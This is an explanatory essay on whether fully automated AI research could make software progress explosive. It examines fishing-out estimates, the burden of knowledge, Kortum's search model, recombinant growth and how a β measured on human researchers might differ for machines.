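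After automation, the growth of the workforce depends on software and compute instead of hiring. Current software growth of 92 per cent a year would be compatible with three outcomes. If staff is the right measure of effort, r is 1.07, and software progress could become explosive. If effort also includes compute and has grown by 115 per cent a year, r is 0.8. Software would then grow four times as fast as compute if better software enlarged the workforce proportionally, but only 0.8 times as fast if experiments were the bottleneck.

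The estimates of r are also uncertain because the data cover different periods. Some efficiency measures in the table begin in 2012, whereas the staff growth figure begins in late 2022. If laboratories expanded more slowly before then, dividing the older rates of progress by the newer rate of staff growth gives too low a value of r.

### How strong the feedback is today

Even with a high r, progress can sustain its own acceleration only once AI does enough of the research. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether current systems have reached that point and concluded, according to Chan and colleagues, that the gains from automating AI research are still below the threshold, but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the study's nine economists work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and write in its *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that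 they want to forecast AI capabilities, including whether progress is about to accelerate.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. This share does not directly measure the strength of the feedback, because tasks that need closer human involvement may slow the rest. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

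In Tadepalli's model, either fishing-out or unfinished automation can stop an explosion. An explosion requires r for the efficiency of AI researchers to be above one and the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. To estimate how fast that share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

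On these figures, automation is advancing about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, though the range runs from 0.6 to 8.2. Efficiency barely meets its condition, with an r of 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability. Slow progress in efficiency, to which fishing-out contributes, is therefore the more likely obstacle in this model. But the model leaves out compute for experiments. The longest task behind the 60 per cent figure also took people only 18.5 hours, so applying it to research projects that last months is an extrapolation.

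Outsiders can hardly check how strong the feedback is. The website Globaia describes METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic as a subjective estimate for one company, and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Better estimates of r would also require figures that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues ask for data on how each company divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

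## Would fishing-out measured on human researchers also hold for machines?

The fishing-out effect measured on human researchers would probably hold only in part for machines. The β of 3.1 for the American economy describes research by people. If their progress slowed because good ideas were running out, machines will face the same shortage. But part of the slowdown may have come from the time people need to catch up with existing knowledge, or from firms spreading researchers over more and more products, and machines may not have these problems.

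### Finding the best ideas first

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, models research as a series of random draws from a distribution of possible production techniques. A draw counts as a breakthrough only if it beats the best technique so far, so breakthroughs become rarer as the best technique improves.

If a laboratory has tested 99 battery materials at random, the next one has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best yet. After 9,999 tests, the chance is 1 in 10,000. These odds help explain why American patenting stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold, which was the puzzle Kortum set out to solve. When the number of tests per year grows exponentially, the extra tests make up for the longer odds, so the number of breakthroughs per year stays constant.

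The odds of an improvement are the same for every distribution, but its size depends on the upper tail, meaning how common exceptionally good techniques are. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds a quality of x is x^(−k). If k is 3, a technique twice as good is eight times as rare. In an exponential distribution, the chance is e^(−x), which makes exceptional draws far rarer. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has no draws above 1. The table shows a typical best result, defined as the quality that one draw in N exceeds.

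| Distribution | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 1.5 | 22 | 464 | 10,000 |
| Pareto, k = 3 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

With k at 3, every 100-fold increase in draws makes the best material 4.6 times as good. In the exponential case, the same increase always adds 4.6 points, which is a shrinking percentage gain. Growth therefore fades in this case even if the number of draws rises exponentially, so Kortum's model can match the steady growth in the American data only with certain distributions.

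In the Pareto case, the model turns into the standard idea production function. The chance that a draw beats the current best, A, is A^(−k). If k is above one, the average improvement when it does is A/(k − 1). With E draws a year, expected progress is

dA/dt = E·A^(1−k)/(k − 1)

The spillover exponent φ is therefore 1 − k, and β equals k. A Pareto distribution has a finite average only if k is above one, so random search from a Pareto distribution with a finite average always brings fishing-out in Jones's sense. Chips don't fit this picture, because their β of about 0.2 would require a k of 0.2, and a typical breakthrough would then multiply the number of transistors by 32. Engineers made much smaller and more regular improvements, presumably because each generation of chips opened up better options for the next.

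Where search works as Kortum describes, all of β would apply to machines too, because the tail is a property of the materials. A robot laboratory that runs 100 times as many tests raises E but does not change k. The same is true of a program that can rule out 99 out of 100 candidates before testing. Either improvement makes research 100 times faster at first, but difficulty then rises as before, from a higher level.

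The exponent β changes only if prediction keeps improving as knowledge grows. If the number of candidates that one test effectively covers rises in proportion to A^q, then β is k − q. A forecast that counts better software as extra researchers may already include part of this gain, and should not add that part again.

### The burden of knowledge

People also become slower at research because they have more to learn. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, trace this argument to a 2009 article by Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the standard equation), who called it the burden of knowledge. As knowledge expands, innovators train for longer, specialise more narrowly, work in larger teams and do their best work later in life.

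A copied program avoids most of this. If a field's new findings take a year to learn, 1,000 people need 1,000 years of study in total, but a company can train one model on the findings and copy it 1,000 or a million times. *Industry 4.0?* also lists the limits of the human brain as one reason accumulated knowledge may become harder to use, and full automation would remove those limits.

It is less clear how much of the measured β comes from this burden. Bloom and colleagues infer research effort from R&D spending, which excludes the years people spend in school before their first research job, so longer schooling can shrink the supply of researchers without lowering their measured productivity. The burden affects β mainly through the paid hours that researchers spend reading, retraining and explaining their work to other specialists.

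Those hours probably explain only a small part of the decline. American TFP roughly quadrupled between 1930 and 2015. If the share of working time left for discovery fell from 80 to 40 per cent over that period, output per researcher would have halved while TFP doubled twice. That would contribute 0.5 to β, about a sixth of the total. Nobody has measured these shares, but even a large change in how researchers spend their time would be small compared with the 41-fold fall in research productivity.

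Machines will have overheads too. Each copy of a model may still have to search a large literature for what is relevant to its problem, and companies have to keep retraining models as knowledge grows. While people remain involved, automation can add to their work. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, cite a study of bioscience laboratories in which researchers spent more time on chores such as standardising data and supervising robots after the laboratories adopted AI.

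### When AI decides what researchers read

AI could relieve the burden by condensing the literature, but may discard something useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used to make highways safer. A specialised AI tool for road engineers might have filtered out research on runways as irrelevant.

In their growth model, AI first refines the stock of knowledge, and human brains then recombine the result into new technology. The amount of refined knowledge, x, is the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI. Research productivity is

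f(x) = F₀·exp(a·ln x − b·(ln x)²)

where F₀ is a constant and x is measured relative to a reference level. The term with a represents useful spillovers, and the term with b the burden on the brain. Productivity rises with x up to a peak and then falls.

Without AI progress, each researcher would achieve less as knowledge accumulated, and growth would gradually fall to zero. If AI improves at a constant rate m, technology eventually grows at m/ν, where ν is the percentage by which the knowledge stock rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. With m at 1 per cent and ν at 0.5, for example, technology grows at 2 per cent. A constant number of researchers can sustain this growth because x stops changing. AI progress offsets the whole rise in difficulty only because the burden of knowledge is the model's sole source of difficulty. The model leaves out any shortage of good ideas.

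Mi and colleagues also find an "AI trap", a middle range of x in which faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive because the spillovers lost to filtering outweigh the effort it saves. The trap is milder than its name suggests. In an illustration with a = 4, b = 1, ν = 1 and a standard value for people's aversion to uneven consumption, it covers values of x between about 4.5 and 7.4. Research productivity at the lower end is only 22 per cent below the peak, so the trap could reduce productivity by at most that much. Long-run growth still rises with faster AI, although more people have to work in research.

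The result doesn't transfer easily to full automation. Mi and colleagues assume that only people can do the creative step and that AI improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in research. They also assume that better AI always passes on less of a given stock of knowledge, which makes sense when the reader is a person with limited attention but less sense when it is a machine that can read everything.

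### Research spread over more products

In the second-wave growth models that compete with Jones's, research productivity falls because firms widen their range of products. If an economy has four times as many products, it needs four times as many researchers to keep each one improving by 2 per cent a year, even though no problem has become harder.

According to Almeida and colleagues, Ang and Madsen (2015) tested this explanation with data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. After adjusting for the number of products, they estimated φ at 0.98, which implies that ideas are barely getting harder to find. But they used population as a proxy for the number of products. Research effort and population both grew over the period, so dividing effort by population removes much of the growth in effort that would otherwise be evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

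Klüppel and Knott (2023) used a more direct measure of research productivity, estimated φ at between 1.02 and 1.24, and found no fishing-out. They agreed that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspect this is because firms have become worse at managing R&D and the economy does too much research relative to development. If they are right, machines could avoid part of the decline through better organisation.

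In second-wave models, firms add products because each innovator needs a monopoly to recover the cost of an invention, and this spreads research thinly. That incentive would remain if competing firms owned the machine researchers. Research might be spread less thinly if one company directed most of the machines, or if they coordinated better than people do.

Trammell writes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that if firms have been wasting most of their research on trivially different products, automated researchers that coordinate well could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. He finds such waste much less plausible than the alternative, that research on a single product runs into steeply diminishing returns. In a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, a larger research workforce is useful only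 if it works on a wider range of products.

In the extreme version, a given production process could improve only up to some maximum rate, however many researchers worked on it. Automation would then still make growth accelerate, but growth would not become infinite at a finite date. For example, if robots initially multiply at 10 per cent a year and the process of building them can improve by at most 5 per cent a year, the growth rate reaches 20 per cent after 14 years and 40 per cent after 28. The main obstacle would be the limit on working in parallel rather than β.

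### Physical limits

Physical limits apply to human and machine researchers alike. An electric motor that turns 90 per cent of its electricity into useful work can improve by only another 11 per cent. Halving the waste raises useful work by 5.6 per cent, halving it again adds 2.6 per cent, and a third halving adds 1.3 per cent. If each step takes the same research effort, growth roughly halves each time even though the motor has barely improved, so β is well above 10 near the limit.

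A β estimated when motors still wasted most of their electricity would have been far lower, because halving the waste brought much larger gains then. Machines would reach such limits on efficiency sooner than people, so a β measured on human researchers may soon be too low for machines.

However, the limit on motors doesn't limit the whole economy, because researchers can leave an exhausted field for a new one as long as new fields keep appearing.

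### New ideas from old ones

New fields often come from combining existing ideas. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, recount an example from Martin Weitzman's 1998 article on recombinant growth. Thomas Edison got the idea of electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the gas distribution system. Weitzman compared ideas to plants that breeders cross to create new varieties, which they can then cross further.

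The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as ingredients are added. Ten ingredients can form about 1,000 combinations, 20 about a million and 30 about a billion. On this view, possible ideas multiply faster than researchers can explore them, so the supply of ideas cannot be the problem. Charles Jones has shown that combination can sustain exponential growth even when exceptional ideas are as rare as in an exponential distribution, provided that the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers evaluate all the combinations.

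Evaluating every combination is a demanding condition even for machines, because each additional ingredient doubles the number of combinations. If computing power grows at 25 per cent a year and does all the evaluation, machines can cover one more ingredient every 2.8 years. Starting from 30 ingredients, they would reach 40 after 28 years. In the exponential case, the best combination would then be only a third better, and its annual improvement would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent. Covering 60 ingredients would take 83 years, and untested combinations would accumulate in the meantime.

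Machines could do much better if they could predict which combinations are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, cited by Almeida and colleagues, argue that AI improves this kind of prediction. In the earlier notation, β is k − q, where q measures how fast the number of candidates covered by each test rises with knowledge. Fishing-out in Jones's sense disappears when q reaches k − 1, and ideas stop getting harder to find even in the weaker sense when q reaches k.

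If the number of ideas rises in proportion to A, the number of pairs rises with the square of A. In an economy with k at 3.1, machines that could screen every pair with negligible computation would raise q to 2 and lower β to 1.1, almost enough to end fishing-out. This assumption overstates what machines could do, because screening takes computation and the value of some combinations can be found only by experiment. People combine ideas too, so the historical β already includes their contribution to q. Machines would lower β further only if their predictions improved faster with knowledge than human judgement did.

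### AI that changes the spillover exponent

Almeida and colleagues build the benefit of recombination directly into the research equation. In one of their three models, AI helps researchers to organise and combine existing knowledge, so φ depends on the ratio of AI technology to other technology:

φ = ln(c + AI technology/other technology)

where c is a constant. With c at zero, φ is −0.7 when the ratio is 0.5, zero when the ratio is 1, and one when it is about 2.7. An economy that accumulates enough AI could therefore leave fishing-out behind completely. At the ratio the paper takes for the United States, about 0.025, φ would be −3.7.

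These values mean little by themselves, because the ratio depends on how economists measure the two stocks, and Almeida and colleagues chose the logarithm instead of estimating it. Their conclusion that an explosion is not imminent also depends on the assumption, in all three models, that research requires humans. After an initial burst, long-run growth in the simulations mostly follows population. In one simulation, ideas shrink by 1.6 per cent a year when population falls by 1 per cent. This contradicts the paper's own equations, which include no loss of knowledge, so the stock of ideas can stop growing but cannot fall.

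AI could also weaken spillovers by steering research towards familiar areas. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger improvements when they succeed. AI makes success more likely, which encourages firms to try more distant combinations. But AI works best in fields with plenty of data, and it may suggest the same ideas to everyone.

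In the version of March 2026, the distance that firms choose is proportional to

α^κ·(1 − α)^(1−κ)

where α is the share of research tasks that AI does and κ is the share at which AI is most useful. With κ at 0.6, distance peaks when AI does 60 per cent of the tasks. It is 27 per cent lower at 90 per cent and 69 per cent lower at 99 per cent. Under full automation it is zero, and knowledge stops growing.

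The fall in distance to zero when people are removed doesn't show whether machines can do research alone, because the formula assumes it. The factor (1 − α) makes the human contribution essential, however capable AI is. A later revision drops this result, and the chosen distance is always above zero. In most of the revision's simulations, distance still rises and then falls as automation increases, but the main reason is competition. When AI helps every firm to innovate, a successful firm keeps its monopoly for a shorter time and has less to gain from a risky project.

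Shorter distances don't necessarily mean slower growth either. In the revised model, cheaper AI leads firms to choose less distant combinations, but knowledge grows faster because more firms enter research and innovations arrive more often. Cheaper AI reduced growth in the March version, and a result that reverses between two versions of a model is weak evidence about real laboratories.

Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research in practice. Bazzichi and colleagues cite "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus" (Hao and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). But people chose to use these tools, often where data was already plentiful. A fully automated laboratory could assign some of its machines to neglected topics, though more of their work would fail.

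### Correcting a human β

In the first years after full automation, a β measured on human researchers is more likely to be too high than too low. Good techniques would still be scarce, but machines would mostly avoid the time that human researchers spend catching up, and they might also avoid the dilution across products.

Even a moderate correction to β matters. If the burden of knowledge accounts for 0.5 of the economy's β of 3.1, and growth of 1 per cent a year in the number of products accounts for another 0.6, the β for machines is 2.0. With λ at 1, the returns to research effort rise from 0.32 to 0.5. If better ideas enlarge the machine workforce, ideas would then grow as fast as hardware instead of about half as fast. Both deductions are guesses, and the second would not apply if machine-run firms kept adding products.

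The burden of knowledge has probably had less time to build up in AI software, since the field is young. But the estimates of r are so close to one that small corrections have large effects. With λ at 1 and Tadepalli's r of 1.07, β is 0.93. If compute stays constant and software initially grows at 92 per cent a year, the standard equation has the level of software becoming infinite after about 17 years. Lowering β by 0.1 shortens this to about seven years.

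Estimates of r based on human researchers could instead be too high for two reasons. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ and therefore r. And as a field approaches its physical limits, β rises above anything in the historical data.
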